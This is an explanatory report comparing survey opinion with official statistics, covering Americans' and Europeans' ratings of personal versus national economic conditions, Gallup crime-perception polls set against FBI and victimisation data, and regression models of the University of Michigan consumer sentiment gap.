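Most surveys compare two ratings instead of asking for a guess. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve's yearly household survey, which questioned over 12,000 people in October 2025 (Lloro, Zabek and Merry, 2026, *Highlights from the 2025 Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking*). The table, based on the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*, shows the share who said they were at least "doing okay" financially and the shares who called the local and national economies good or excellent. The last two columns subtract the share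 for the national economy from the share for own finances, and the share who felt worse off than a year earlier from the share who felt better off.

| Year | Own finances | Local economy | National economy | Own minus national | Better off minus worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74% | 57% | 41% | 33 | +18 |
| 2018 | 75% | 64% | 51% | 24 | +18 |
| 2019 | 75% | 63% | 50% | 25 | +18 |
| 2020 | 75% | 43% | 26% | 49 | +1 |
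| 2021 | 78% | 48% | 24% | 54 | +5 |
| 2022 | 73% | 38% | 18% | 55 | −16 |
| 2023 | 72% | 42% | 22% | 50 | −11 |
| 2024 | 73% | 46% | 29% | 44 | −6 |
| 2025 | 73% | 45% | 26% | 47 | −5 |

The gap between Americans' ratings of their own finances and of the national economy widened by 22 points between 2019 and 2025, from 25 to 47, because the national rating fell by 24 points while the personal one fell by 2. The increase is only 14 points when measured from 2017, when Americans rated the national economy lower than they did in 2019.

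Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) suggests that this gap could explain why consumers kept spending while measures of their confidence hit record lows. People who feel secure about their own finances may keep spending even if they think the country is doing badly.

### Can the country be doing badly if most people are fine?

In 2025, 73% of American adults said they were doing okay financially, but this does not prove that the public's rating of the national economy is mistaken. If people report their own finances honestly, the figure does show that most adults are not in financial difficulty, because that question is only about the total of individual lives. Rating the national economy is a different question, for several reasons.

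The size of the gap depends partly on the wording of the answers. People rate their own finances as "living comfortably", "doing okay", "just getting by" or "finding it difficult to get by", and the economy as excellent, good, only fair or poor. Ritchie notes that these categories probably mean slightly different things to people. "Doing okay" sounds closer to "only fair" than to "good". If only the 34% who said they were living comfortably counted as doing well, the difference from the national rating in 2025 would be 8 points instead of 47.

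A country also has things that no household owns a share of, such as courts, public debt, armed forces and a climate. According to the Pew Research Center, Americans have come to trust each other and their institutions less in recent decades, and someone may think this is bad for the country even though it doesn't show in their own finances. These shared things matter more when a survey asks how the country is doing in general than when it asks about the economy, but a person could still reasonably rate the economy lower because the government borrows too much.

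Averages also hide the minority who are doing badly. The 27% of American adults who were not doing okay amount to roughly 70 million people. The share doing okay stayed at 73% overall between 2024 and 2025, but it rose from 77% to 79% among White adults and fell from 65% to 60% among Black adults. Among adults who had not finished high school, it fell to 41%, from 54% in 2019. Respondents who are comfortable themselves may rate the economy lower because these people are struggling.

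The growth of the difference is better evidence than its size, because many of these objections apply equally in every year. "Good" may be a harder standard to meet than "doing okay", but if it was just as much harder in 2019, subtracting one year's difference from the other's removes the effect. The same is true of people's habit of presenting their own finances in a good light. Whatever explains the 22-point increase must have changed between 2019 and 2025.

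People's own finances could still explain the fall in the national rating. The personal column of the table measures how people are managing, and it hardly moved, but the last column measures whether their finances are improving, and it moved a great deal. In 2019, people who felt better off than a year earlier outnumbered those who felt worse off by 18 percentage points. By 2022, those who felt worse off were ahead by 16 points. Over the same period, the share of Americans rating the national economy good or excellent fell from 50% to 18%. By this measure, Americans had good reason to rate the economy lower. But changes in people's finances do not explain the low rating in 2021, when slightly more people felt better off than worse off and only 24% rated the national economy good or excellent. Prices are the obvious other candidate, since 58% of adults told the Federal Reserve in 2025 that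 price changes over the past year had made their finances worse.

The local ratings are evidence against attributing the whole increase to false beliefs about distant places. People can see their local shops and employers for themselves, yet their ratings of the local economy fell by 18 points between 2019 and 2025, almost as much as their ratings of the national economy. The gap between the two, which are rated on the same scale, grew only from 13 points to 19.

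### The same scale for the household and the country

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys avoid the problem of mismatched answers by asking people to rate their household's finances and their national economy with the same four options, from "very good" to "very bad". In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), with interviews from March and April 2026, 75% of people in the EU rated their household's finances as good, 70% their own job situation, 46% the situation in their country and 38% its economy. Wording cannot explain the 37-point gap between ratings of household finances and the national economy. The table shows the share answering "very good" or "rather good" in a few countries.

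| | Household finances | National economy | European economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 75% | 38% | 44% |
| Denmark | 90% | 92% | 69% |
| Poland | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Germany | 80% | 32% | 37% |
| France | 72% | 19% | 29% |
| Greece | 53% | 15% | 37% |
| Finland | 87% | 22% | 48% |

People rated their own finances above the national economy in 26 of the 27 member states. Danes rated the two about equally, so human psychology does not always produce a large difference. The Greek figure shows that people do not always call their own finances good.

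Finland has the largest difference, at 65 points. Only 8% of Finns called their country's employment situation good and 90% called it bad, while 75% were content with their own job situation. Both ratings can be accurate, because a country with one worker in ten unemployed has a serious jobs problem even though the other nine have jobs.

The same arithmetic helps explain an older Eurobarometer series that Our World in Data presents as evidence of personal optimism. From 1995 to 2015, around 60% of Europeans expected their own job situation to stay the same over the coming year, and about 20% expected it to improve. These shares barely moved, while expectations for the national economy sank in recessions. Most people keep their jobs in a recession, so expectations about their own jobs should stay fairly steady while expectations for the national economy rise and fall with the economy.

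Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) includes a yearly series that uses the same wording to ask about the country and about people's own lives. In late 2025, 66% of 23,642 people in 30 countries agreed that it had been a bad year for their country, and 50% that it had been a bad year for them and their family. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the figures were 90% and 70%. The gap was 15 points in 2019, 20 in 2020 and 16 in 2025, so across these countries there is no lasting increase like the American one. The gap varied widely by country. In France, 85% called 2025 a bad year for the country and 45% a bad year for themselves, while in Singapore slightly more people said the year had been bad for them than said it had been bad for the country.

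In the European Parliament's autumn 2025 survey, 76% of EU citizens were optimistic about their own and their family's future and 57% about their country's, according to BTA's *Eurobarometer Survey*. The same share were optimistic about the EU's future, while 52% were pessimistic about the world's. By the next survey, which the Parliament published in July 2026, that share had risen to 58%, as Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026) reports.

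### Why people rate their own lives higher

The most common explanation is that people know their own lives directly but know the country mostly through the news, which covers bad events more than good ones. Ritchie pictures this as a set of circles around the respondent, who has full information about themselves, less about their neighbourhood, and very little about the country and the world. There is good evidence for this. In a survey from the early 1990s that Our World in Data reproduces, people in most countries rated the environment of their own community better than the nation's, and the nation's better than the world's. Americans also rate crime as far less serious in their own area than nationally. Ritchie cites British polling in which 32% called immigration an important issue for the country and 4% called it important to them personally. Inflation, which everyone experiences directly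 when they shop, was the exception, with little difference between the two figures.

Overall, however, Europeans rate the European economy higher than their own country's, and they do so in 17 of the 27 member states. This would not be expected if distance alone made people gloomy. Greeks and Finns think much better of Europe's economy than of their own, while Danes think worse of it. People who know little about a distant economy may rate it as middling, which would look optimistic in a country that is doing badly and pessimistic in one that is doing well. Domestic news may affect these ratings more than distance does.

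Others explain the difference by how much control people feel they have. Martin Seligman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, links optimism to feeling in charge of events, and people have more say over their own lives than over a nation's. In an Ipsos survey that Ritchie cites, 72% of Britons disagreed that they could influence decisions affecting the whole country, compared with 56% for decisions affecting their local area. This shows that people feel less control over larger things, but not that the feeling makes them gloomy. Testing that would require comparing, within one survey, the ratings of people who feel powerless with the ratings of people who do not. Control also explains hopes for next year better than ratings of the present, since being able to change a situation does not make it good today.

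Finally, people may rate their own lives too highly, either to impress an interviewer or because they overrate their prospects. Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, calls the second tendency the optimism bias. Newlyweds, for example, tend to dismiss the possibility of divorce, although about 40% of British marriages end that way. The wish to impress an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation, because Ipsos' *Predictions* survey was online and still found a difference.

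The Federal Reserve's survey allows a better check because it also includes questions about specific events and sums of money, which leave less room for a flattering answer. In 2025, 63% of adults said they could cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, the same share as in 2019. In both years, about a quarter had skipped medical treatment because of its cost, and 16% had left some bills unpaid in the month before the 2025 survey. These answers are consistent with roughly a quarter of adults struggling, a share that has barely changed, so the 73% who say they are doing okay are probably not exaggerating much.

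People can also be pessimistic about their own lives when the question is specific. The Portugal News (2026) reports a survey of more than 26,000 people across the EU in which 29% expected their own finances to get worse in the coming years and only 18% expected their standard of living to improve. In France, 44% expected to be worse off within five years.

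## Yearly crime polls set against crime statistics

Crime allows a firmer test than the economy because Gallup asks Americans whether crime has risen or fallen over the past year, and two separate official series show whether it did. Gallup first asked about local crime in 1972 and about national crime in 1989. Since 2000 it has asked both questions every year except 2012, usually in October.

### Two ways of counting crime

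The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) adds up the crimes that police forces record. Its violent total covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and its property total covers burglary, car theft and other theft, according to USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026). Police forces take part voluntarily, and the 2025 figures come from more than 17,000 of them, serving almost 329 million people, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). In October 2021, 74% of Americans told Gallup that crime was up, but a change in reporting made that year's FBI figures unusable for comparison, so there is no reliable police figure to check their answers against.

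The US government has run the National Crime Victimization Survey since the early 1970s. Each year interviewers question about 240,000 people aged 12 or over, in about 150,000 households. The survey excludes murder, because the victims cannot answer, and crimes against businesses, such as shoplifting. It includes simple assault, meaning attacks without a weapon or serious injury, which the FBI's violent crime total leaves out.

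Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the survey and the FBI's figures have mostly, but not always, moved together. The best-known recent disagreement was in 2022, when the survey's rate of violence rose by about two-fifths while the FBI at first reported a small fall. The survey also could not pick up the nearly 30% rise in homicides in 2020, because it covers only living victims.

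Both official series show that crime fell in 2025, but by different amounts. The FBI counted 9.3% fewer violent crimes and 12.4% fewer property crimes than in 2024. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* reports a 25% fall in violence other than simple assault (from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people) and a 19% fall in property crime. With simple assault included, the change in violence was not statistically significant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in 2025* (2026). Someone who counts simple assault as crime could therefore, with some official support, have said that violence was "the same" in 2025. The bureau also redesigned its questionnaire, which now picks up much more crime, so the 2025 estimates are not comparable with those from before 2024.

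### The country and the respondent's own area

The table shows the share of Americans who said there was more crime than a year earlier, based on Gallup's trend tables and its later polls.

| Year | More crime in the US | More crime in my area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 89% | 54% | 35 |
| 1998 | 52% | 31% | 21 |
| 2001 | 41% | 26% | 15 |
| 2005 | 67% | 47% | 20 |
| 2014 | 63% | 44% | 19 |
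| 2019 | 64% | 43% | 21 |
| 2020 | 78% | 38% | 40 |
| 2023 | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| 2024 | 64% | 49% | 15 |
| 2025 | 49% | 30% | 19 |

During the 1990s, the share of respondents who said crime was rising fell as crime did, though late and from a high level. It then stopped following crime downwards. From 2005 to 2024, an average of 69% said national crime was up, according to Lopez and Graham, although crime rates fell in nearly every year. In October 2007, Gallup's *Perceptions of Crime Problem Remain Curiously Negative* contrasted the public's worsening view with government figures.

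Local answers averaged 47% over the same years, about 20 points lower. This gap is hard to reconcile with accurate beliefs, since the country consists of the areas where people live. A sharp rise in crime in a few places could explain it in a single year, but not year after year while the national rate was falling. The statistics suggest that people are too pessimistic about the country rather than too optimistic about their own area.

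Answers about local crime also lean towards pessimism, but less strongly. In every poll from 2005 to 2023 except those of 2018 and 2020, more people said there was "more" crime in their area than said "less". "Less" led by 3 points in 2018 and 1 point in 2020. Between 1972 and 1981, when crime was climbing towards its peak of the early 1990s, the share saying "more" averaged about 50%, hardly above the recent figure. The share saying "less" rose from 10% in 1972 to 28% in 2023, mostly as fewer people volunteered that crime was about the same. So some people did notice the long fall in crime, though it barely reduced the share who reported a rise.

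The gap between national and local ratings is even wider when people are asked how serious crime is, rather than whether it is rising. In 2023, 63% of respondents called crime extremely or very serious in the country, compared with 17% in their own area. Gallup's explanation is that people can draw on experience when judging local crime but rely on more subjective impressions of crime nationally.

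The 2020 results give the explanation some support. The share of people saying crime had risen nationally went up by 14 points, while the share saying it had risen locally fell by 5. The share of households telling Gallup they had experienced a crime dropped to 20%, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2000. Murder had risen sharply, but most people had seen less crime, so both answers were defensible.

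### What predicts the answers

Lopez and Graham compared the yearly share of Gallup respondents who said crime had risen with crime rates by eye, because missing years ruled out a stricter analysis. They concluded that opinion follows the homicide rate more closely than it follows overall crime or violent victimisation. The share rose with the jump in homicides in 2020 and fell with the drop from 2023 to 2024. A series of about 30 readings with only two or three large changes in homicide cannot establish this firmly.

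They then combined the answers of about 7,500 respondents from 2009 to 2021 with crime rates for their counties and characteristics of their neighbourhoods, and estimated how each factor was associated with saying "more", holding the others constant. They report the results as odds, the chance of giving an answer divided by the chance of not giving it. A person with a 69% chance of saying "more" has odds of about 2.2 to 1. The last column of the table applies each result to such a person.

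| Respondent's characteristic | Change in the odds of saying national crime is up | A 69% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the president | −55% | 50% |
| Is a man | −50% | 53% |
| Thinks it is a good time to find a job | −30% | 61% |
| Has some college education | −18% | 65% |
| Is one step more conservative, on a five-step scale | +16% | 72% |
| Household suffered one more type of crime in the past year | +30% | 74% |
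| Favours the death penalty | +47% | 77% |

Approving of the president was associated with a larger difference than being a victim of crime. For the local question, the two associations were about equally strong. Each extra type of crime multiplied the odds by 1.56, and approval cut them by 36%. This fits the idea that experience matters more for local judgements. The direction of cause is uncertain, however, and Lopez and Graham point out that someone may approve of the president because they believe crime is down.

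Party membership made no significant difference in the full model, but that model also included presidential approval and ideology, through which party would be expected to work. The result can therefore show only that party adds little once those two are accounted for.

Respondents in counties with more property crime were more likely to say that crime had risen, both nationally and locally, while the rate of violent crime made no significant difference once the model included the other variables. But the model used the county's crime rate rather than its change over the year, and a county with a lot of theft can still have less than it had last year. Some people seem to answer a question about whether crime has risen by judging how much crime there is.

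The result on violent crime is compatible with the finding that national opinion follows homicide, because the first compares people living in different counties and the second compares the whole country at different dates. A rise in murders reported nationwide could increase the share of people saying "more" in safe and dangerous counties alike, and that increase would not show up in the county comparison.

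Poverty and other neighbourhood features affected people's fear but not whether they thought crime had risen. Gallup measures fear by asking people whether there is any area within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. In 2024, 35% said yes, the same share as in 1968. The rate of violent victimisation had fallen from 79.8 per 1,000 people in the 1990s to 23.3. Lopez and Graham stress that fear is an emotion, so a steady level of it is not a factual error.

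### The fall in pessimism from 2024 to 2026

Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who said national crime was up fell from 64% to 49% in the year to October 2025. The share who said local crime was up fell from 49% to 30%, and the share afraid to walk alone at night fell to 31%. In the autumn 2026 poll, 46% said national crime was up, the lowest share since 2001.

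Crime had fallen a great deal by then. The homicide rate for 2025 was 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since 1900, according to ABC News. Car theft fell by almost 23%. The FBI has reported that crime kept falling in the first half of 2026, and homicides in the cities that the Council on Criminal Justice follows were 18% lower than in the first half of 2025. If public opinion responds to large changes in homicide, it should have become more hopeful during this period.

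There are reasons to doubt that the polls show the public learning that crime has fallen. According to Asher, Republicans account for most of the fall since 2024 in the share saying crime was rising, after their party won the presidency, while Democrats became more likely to say so. Only 33% of respondents correctly said "less" in 2025, during one of the steepest falls in crime on record.

Earlier periods of optimism did not last either. In 2018, when 60% said there was more crime, Gallup found it encouraging that the gap between opinion and official crime rates was closing, but in 2020, 78% said so. The lowest figure, 41%, came in October 2001. According to Lopez and Graham, 2000 to 2001 was the only point between 2000 and 2014 when crime other than homicide did not fall, so the public was most optimistic in one of the few years when there was some basis for saying "more".

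A change of president is unlikely to explain the whole movement. Gallup's polls of 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2021 each followed a change of party in the White House, and the national share moved by only 2 to 7 points from the previous poll, because the two parties' supporters shifted in opposite directions or shifted little. The 15-point fall in 2025 was at least twice as large as any of these changes, and the share had already fallen by 13 points in 2024, before the presidency changed. Most likely, falling crime and the change of president both contributed, but they came so close together that these polls cannot show how much each did. A clearer test would need a year in which crime keeps falling under a president of the other party.

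### When "more" is a reasonable answer

Gallup does not define "crime", so respondents may have been thinking mainly of murder. That would justify many of the answers given in 2020 and 2021, but not those from the 1990s, when homicide fell steeply and 71% said "more" in 1996. Nor would it justify the answers from 2000 to 2014, when homicide was roughly stable and over half said "more" in every poll after 2001, or the answers from 2025. Attention to murder can help explain why the share saying "more" rises and falls, but not why it is usually so high.

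Fraud may better explain why so many people say crime is rising, and neither the FBI's violent crime total nor its property crime total includes it. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 69% of respondents worried at least occasionally about identity theft and 53% about being tricked by a scammer, compared with 22% about murder. A person who thinks first of scams could well believe that crime is growing. But worry about identity theft fell by only 3 points from its 2023 level of 72%, while the share saying national crime was up fell by 28 points. Fraud may explain a fairly constant group of "more" answers, but something else must account for the swings.

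People may also be thinking of disorder that never reaches police records, such as vandalism, thefts too small to report, or drug use in the street. The victimisation survey covers vandalism and small thefts against people and households, and it also shows a long decline. Lopez and Graham have not yet studied disorder, so there is no direct test for the kinds the survey leaves out.

Gallup's questions on victimisation support this explanation more than the official series do. In both 2005 and 2023, 16% of respondents said someone had stolen money or property from their household in the past year. The share reporting vandalism was 15% in 2005 and 16% in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the FBI's property crime rate halved. With about 1,000 respondents a year, the survey shares can be off by two or three points, and people sometimes place an older theft within the past year. Still, someone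 relying on what had happened to their own household and their friends would have had little reason to notice a fall.

Gallup's polls suggest that many people were right about crime in their own areas in the early 2020s. The share of households hit by at least one of seven crimes rose from 20% in 2020 to 23% in 2021 and 28% in 2023. Over the same years, the share of people saying local crime was up rose from 38% to 51% and then 55%. Car thefts spiked in 2022 and 2023, when a method of stealing certain Kia and Hyundai models spread on social media. But in 2016, when victimisation was even higher, at 29%, only 45% said local crime was up.

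The weakest defense of respondents who say crime has risen is that they are thinking of a period longer than one year. According to USAFacts, the violent crime rate fell by 32.8% between 2005 and 2025, and the property crime rate fell by 56.0%. Since 1991, violent crime has risen or held steady in only six years, and property crime in only two. The main exception is for respondents comparing 2021 or 2022 with the years just before the pandemic, and then chiefly for homicide. This exception doesn't apply to the latest polls. *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* (Asher, 2026) shows that recorded violent crime in 2025 was at its lowest since 1968, so it was lower than in any year that most Americans can remember.

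### England and Wales

England and Wales also have a police count and a large victimisation survey, and the two have moved in opposite directions for a decade. Police recorded 6.6 million crimes in a year, up from 4.2 million in 2014–15, according to The Independent's *The areas in England and Wales with the highest levels of crime*. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews about 30,000 people, shows a long decline. *Lawless Britain*, by the journalist Nelson (2026), reports that in the year to June 2026 crime excluding fraud was 78% below its 1995 peak, and violence was at its lowest since the survey began in 1981.

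Changes in recording explain part of the conflict. Police-recorded robbery of businesses rose by 67%, mostly because forces began recording violent shop theft as robbery in April 2025. The survey also misses crimes against shops because it interviews people, not shops. Recorded shoplifting reached its highest level since current recording practices began in 2003, and customers who witness it see real crime that the survey does not count.

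In February 2025, Ipsos asked 1,087 British adults online how crime had changed over the past 12 months. Ipsos' *Public perceptions of the state of crime and policing in Britain* (2025) reports that 62% said crime had gone up in the UK as a whole and 10% said it had gone down. For their local area, the figures were 37% and 9%. The 25-point gap between the "up" answers is close to the American one. Ipsos also offered "stayed about the same", and 45% chose it for their area, three times the share who volunteered it to Gallup in 2023. Some of the Americans who say local crime is up or down would probably choose that answer if it were offered.

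It is doubtful that the 62% of people in Britain who said crime had risen had detected a real increase. One set of official figures appeared to support them. The Office for National Statistics (2025) estimated from survey data that there were 9.4 million crimes, including fraud, in the year to March 2025, 7% more than in the year before. But one quarter later, it found no significant change between the years to June 2024 and June 2025.

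Attention to particular crimes does not seem to be the reason either, since Britons believe that every type of crime YouGov asked about is rising. King's College London's *Public perceptions of crime at odds with reality, study finds* (2026) reports that they also overestimate how dangerous the country is. However, the Ipsos result is a single poll, and the matching rise in the headline figure depended partly on whether fraud was included. Gallup leaves that choice to each respondent.

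## Economic sentiment set against economic statistics

Researchers can check a crime poll against an official count of crimes, but the economy has many official series and no agreed way to combine them. Economists therefore estimate how public sentiment used to move with unemployment, inflation and share prices, then check whether it still does. In the United States, sentiment stopped following its earlier pattern around 2021.

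The usual measure of economic sentiment is the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment. In May 2026 it fell to a record low of 44.8, against an average of 78 over the last 20 years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar* (2026). The latest reading, a preliminary one for December, is 55.7, up from 51.5 in November but still well below that average (Reuters, *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December*, 2026). The blogger besttrousers (2026) points out that before the pandemic the index fell below 55.5 in only three months: April and May 1980, and November 2008, during the financial crisis. When the index stood at 55.5 in March 2026, unemployment was 4.4% and inflation 2.4%, rates that would normally accompany much higher sentiment.

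### Five questions and one number

Each month the University of Michigan asks a sample of Americans five questions, which its *Index Calculations* sets out word for word. Two are about whether the respondent's household is better or worse off financially than a year ago, and whether it will be better or worse off a year from now. Two are about whether the country will have good or bad times over the next twelve months, and whether the next five years will bring "continuous good times" or periods of widespread unemployment or depression. The fifth is about whether now is a good or bad time to buy big household items such as a refrigerator.

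For each question, Michigan takes the percentage of favourable replies, subtracts the percentage of unfavourable ones and adds 100. If 30% of people say they are better off than a year ago and 45% say they are worse off, the score is 85. The index combines the five scores, x₁ to x₅:

Index = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / 6.7558 + 2.0

The divisor comes from the results for 1966, the base year, and the 2.0 corrects for changes in the sample design. The index therefore ranges from 2, if every reply is unfavourable, to 150, if every reply is favourable, and equals 76 when the two balance. In May, when the index was 44.8, unfavourable replies exceeded favourable ones by an average of 42 percentage points per question. In December, when it was 55.7, the difference was 27 points.

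As with the yearly crime question, the index counts only the direction of a reply, so a family that is slightly worse off lowers it as much as one that has lost its home.

Most of these replies, like broad ratings of the country, are hard to call mistaken, because three of the five questions ask for forecasts and a fourth asks for a judgement. Brookings' *Is the economic news becoming more negative* contrasts them with less common questions about facts. In March 2023, for example, 46% of Americans wrongly told the polling firm Morning Consult that the country was in a recession.

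Other indexes use different questions. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *Good Macro, Bad Micro* (2026) that the Consumer Confidence Index from the Conference Board, a business research group, responds more to jobs, while Michigan's index responds more to prices. He finds that Michigan's index departs furthest and most persistently from the economic data. Morning Consult's daily index, which shares some of Michigan's questions, was 23% below its pre-pandemic peak when he wrote. Michigan's switch from telephone to web interviews lowered its readings somewhat, but Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) corrects for that and still finds sentiment low in December.

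### Measuring the gap

Kyla Scanlon, a writer on economics, coined the word "vibecession" in 2022 for a period with "the vibes of a recession, but maybe not the economic reality". Economists put a number on the idea with a regression, a method for finding the weights with which several variables best reproduce another one. Bernstein and Daniel Posthumus use this version in SIEPR's *The way we were* (2026), a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research:

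S = a + b₁U + b₂I + b₃R + b₄C + e

S is the Michigan index in a given month, U the unemployment rate, I inflation over the past year, R the quarterly return on the S&P 500 index of American shares, and C the monthly change in inflation-adjusted consumer spending. The residual, e, is the part of S that the other terms do not account for. Bernstein and Posthumus chose the constant a and the weights b₁ to b₄ that best fitted the data from 1990 to 2019. They then applied those weights to later values of U, I, R and C to predict what sentiment would have been if the old pattern had held. The sentiment gap is the difference between that prediction and the actual index.

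Using a simpler model of this kind, besttrousers predicts the index from unemployment, inflation and interest rates. For January 2024, when unemployment was 3.7% and inflation 3.1%, the prediction was about 100, 21 points above the actual figure of 79. By March 2026 the gap was about 40 points.

A regression will usually fit the years it was fitted to, so the good match before 2020 proves little by itself. Bernstein and Posthumus refitted their regression using only data up to 2015. It predicted 2015 to 2019 well and failed only after 2020, which is good evidence that the old pattern was real and that something ended it.

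A large residual means that Americans now rate the economy lower than they did at times between 1990 and 2019 when the same four figures looked similar. It does not show why, and people may have been too cheerful in the earlier period. The residual also includes the effects of everything the four series leave out, including rents, interest rates, politics, the news and changes in the survey itself. Calling it "vibes" assumes that the four series leave out nothing economic that affects sentiment.

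The weights also come from a period when inflation was fairly stable. The variance of yearly inflation was 7.7 from 1960 to 1989 and has been 1.7 since. A prediction for 2022, when inflation was around 8%, therefore depends on a range of inflation that barely appears in the fitted years. This matters less for 2024, when inflation and unemployment had returned to familiar levels but the gap remained.

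### The cost of borrowing

In 2023 inflation fell and unemployment stayed low, but sentiment remained poor. In *Consumers Regard the Cost of Money as Part of the Cost of Living*, Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues (2024), including the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, proposed that the official inflation figure was leaving out the cost of borrowing. The US Consumer Price Index (CPI) included mortgage rates until 1983 and car-loan rates until 1998. By 2023 American house prices were almost 50% higher than at the start of the pandemic, and mortgage rates had tripled from their 2021 low. The interest on a new mortgage for the average house had more than tripled, and none of this entered the CPI directly.

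The four economists rebuilt the CPI using the pre-1983 method, added the interest on other household loans, and ran the sentiment regression again. With official inflation, sentiment in 2023 averaged 2.1 standard deviations below the prediction. A standard deviation is a typical distance between a reading and the long-run average. With the rebuilt measure, the gap shrank by about 70%, to 0.6. Adding grocery and petrol prices to the original regression left the gap nearly unchanged.

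Two other findings support the account. In November 2023, 68% of respondents to the Michigan survey said it was a bad time to buy a house because interest rates were high, the largest share since 1982. And in the early 1980s, when the CPI still included mortgage costs, borrowing conditions were unrelated to the part of sentiment that the official figures did not explain, as one would expect if the CPI already reflected those costs.

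However, the rebuilt index measures the cost of a new loan. Most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so their payments did not change when rates rose. The tripled interest costs affected people who were buying or hoping to buy.

The later course of sentiment is a bigger problem for the borrowing-cost explanation, which fits 2023 well but 2026 poorly. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that people react to the growth of interest rates rather than their level, and they expected rate cuts to lift the mood. Sentiment did improve at first. Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer (2024) report in *The True Cost of Living* that in March 2024 it reached its highest level in almost three years. But the growth measure compares today's rates with those of the previous three years, and by 2026 those were years of high rates too. On this account the gap should have shrunk, but it roughly doubled.

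### Prices above their old path

Bernstein and Posthumus look at the price level (how much things cost), as distinct from inflation (how fast prices are rising). In a hypothetical example, a basket of groceries costs $100 at the start, and shoppers are used to prices rising by 2% a year.

| Year | Inflation | Price of basket | Price if inflation had stayed at 2% | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $102.00 | $102.00 | 0% |
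| 2 | 8% | $110.16 | $104.04 | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | $116.77 | $106.12 | 10% |
| 4 | 3% | $120.27 | $108.24 | 11% |
| 5 | 2% | $122.68 | $110.41 | 11% |

By year 5 inflation is back to normal, so a regression that includes only inflation predicts a normal mood, even though the basket still costs 11% more than shoppers had expected.

Bernstein and Posthumus measured this excess in the real data. They extended the 2014 to 2019 trend in consumer prices to the present and calculated the difference between the logarithms of the actual and trend price levels, which is close to the percentage excess when the difference is small. When they added this measure to the regression as a fifth variable, the gap closed entirely. In 2024 and 2025 sentiment was even better than predicted.

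A perfect fit should raise some suspicion. Prices stayed close to their trend before 2020, so the earlier years contain almost no evidence of what happens to sentiment when prices leave it. Bernstein and Posthumus report that the new variable did not change the fit for 1990 to 2019, as one would expect, since it barely moved in those years. Nearly all of its explanatory power comes from a single jump. In *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, the economist Paul Krugman makes the general objection that many things changed with the pandemic, so a series that jumps in 2021 and stays up may only mark that something changed, without identifying what.

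The price variable also overcorrects on the Conference Board's index, where the gap between actual and predicted sentiment was smaller to begin with. Once the regression includes the variable, Americans are more cheerful than predicted.

The economist Arthur Okun's "misery index" adds the unemployment rate to the past year's inflation. Bernstein and Posthumus replaced the one-year figure with four-year inflation, a cruder way to represent a longer memory of inflation. The new index stayed high after 2022, as pessimism did, but it rose in 2023 and 2024 while sentiment improved, and has fallen steeply since while sentiment worsened.

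### Six models compared

In April 2026, the data journalist G. Elliott Morris tested several explanations in *It's the prices, stupid*. He fitted six models to data from 1997 to 2019 and measured how far each one's predictions were from the Michigan index in later years. His variables included core PCE, the Federal Reserve's preferred inflation measure, which excludes food and energy, and a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco index that scores how positive or negative economic news coverage is.

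| Model | Variables | Average miss after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unemployment, CPI inflation, share prices | 20 points |
| 2 | The same, with core PCE inflation instead of CPI | About half of that |
| 3 | Model 2 plus petrol prices | Barely better |
| 4 | Model 3 plus the tone of economic news | Better, but about twice the miss of models 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Model 4 plus the excess of prices over their old trend | 5.8 points |
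| 6 | Model 4 plus the share of people who say higher prices have made their finances worse | 4.7 points |

Swapping one respectable inflation measure for another between models 1 and 2 removed about half of the gap, which shows how much its size depends on the researcher's choices. It is odd that leaving out food and energy reduced the gap so much, since groceries and petrol are what people complain about.

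Model 6 has the best score, but its extra variable comes from the Michigan survey itself. One of the five index questions is whether people are better or worse off than a year ago. Michigan asks those who say they are worse off why, and Morris uses the share who blame higher prices. Everyone he counts has therefore already given an answer that lowers the index.

The formula shows how much this contributes to the fit. If 30% of respondents switch from "about the same" to "worse off, because of prices" and nothing else changes, the first score drops by 30 points and the index by 30 / 6.7558, or 4.4 points. If those people would otherwise have said "better off", the index drops by 8.9 points. Someone in a bad mood for another reason may also be quicker to blame prices and to give gloomy answers to the other four questions. Model 6 shows that the Michigan answers are correlated, but not what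 causes them.

Model 5 is the better evidence because its price variable comes from official statistics, and it performs only about one point worse. Morris also ran the test backwards, fitting the models to 2004–2026 and predicting the late 1990s, when sentiment was unusually high. The models without a price-level variable predicted sentiment 11 to 15 points too low, and adding either price variable removed most of that error. This partly answers the objection that the excess only reflects the pandemic, since weights fitted to recent years also worked for a boom more than two decades earlier.

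### The test of the 1970s and 1980s

Bernstein and Posthumus report that people did not resent prices running ahead of their expectations even when inflation peaked at 14.6% in 1980, or at least that the usual economic statistics already captured their resentment. They fitted models to data from 1959 to 1979 and used them to predict sentiment in the following years. The model without the price variable tracked sentiment closely, and the model with it did slightly worse.

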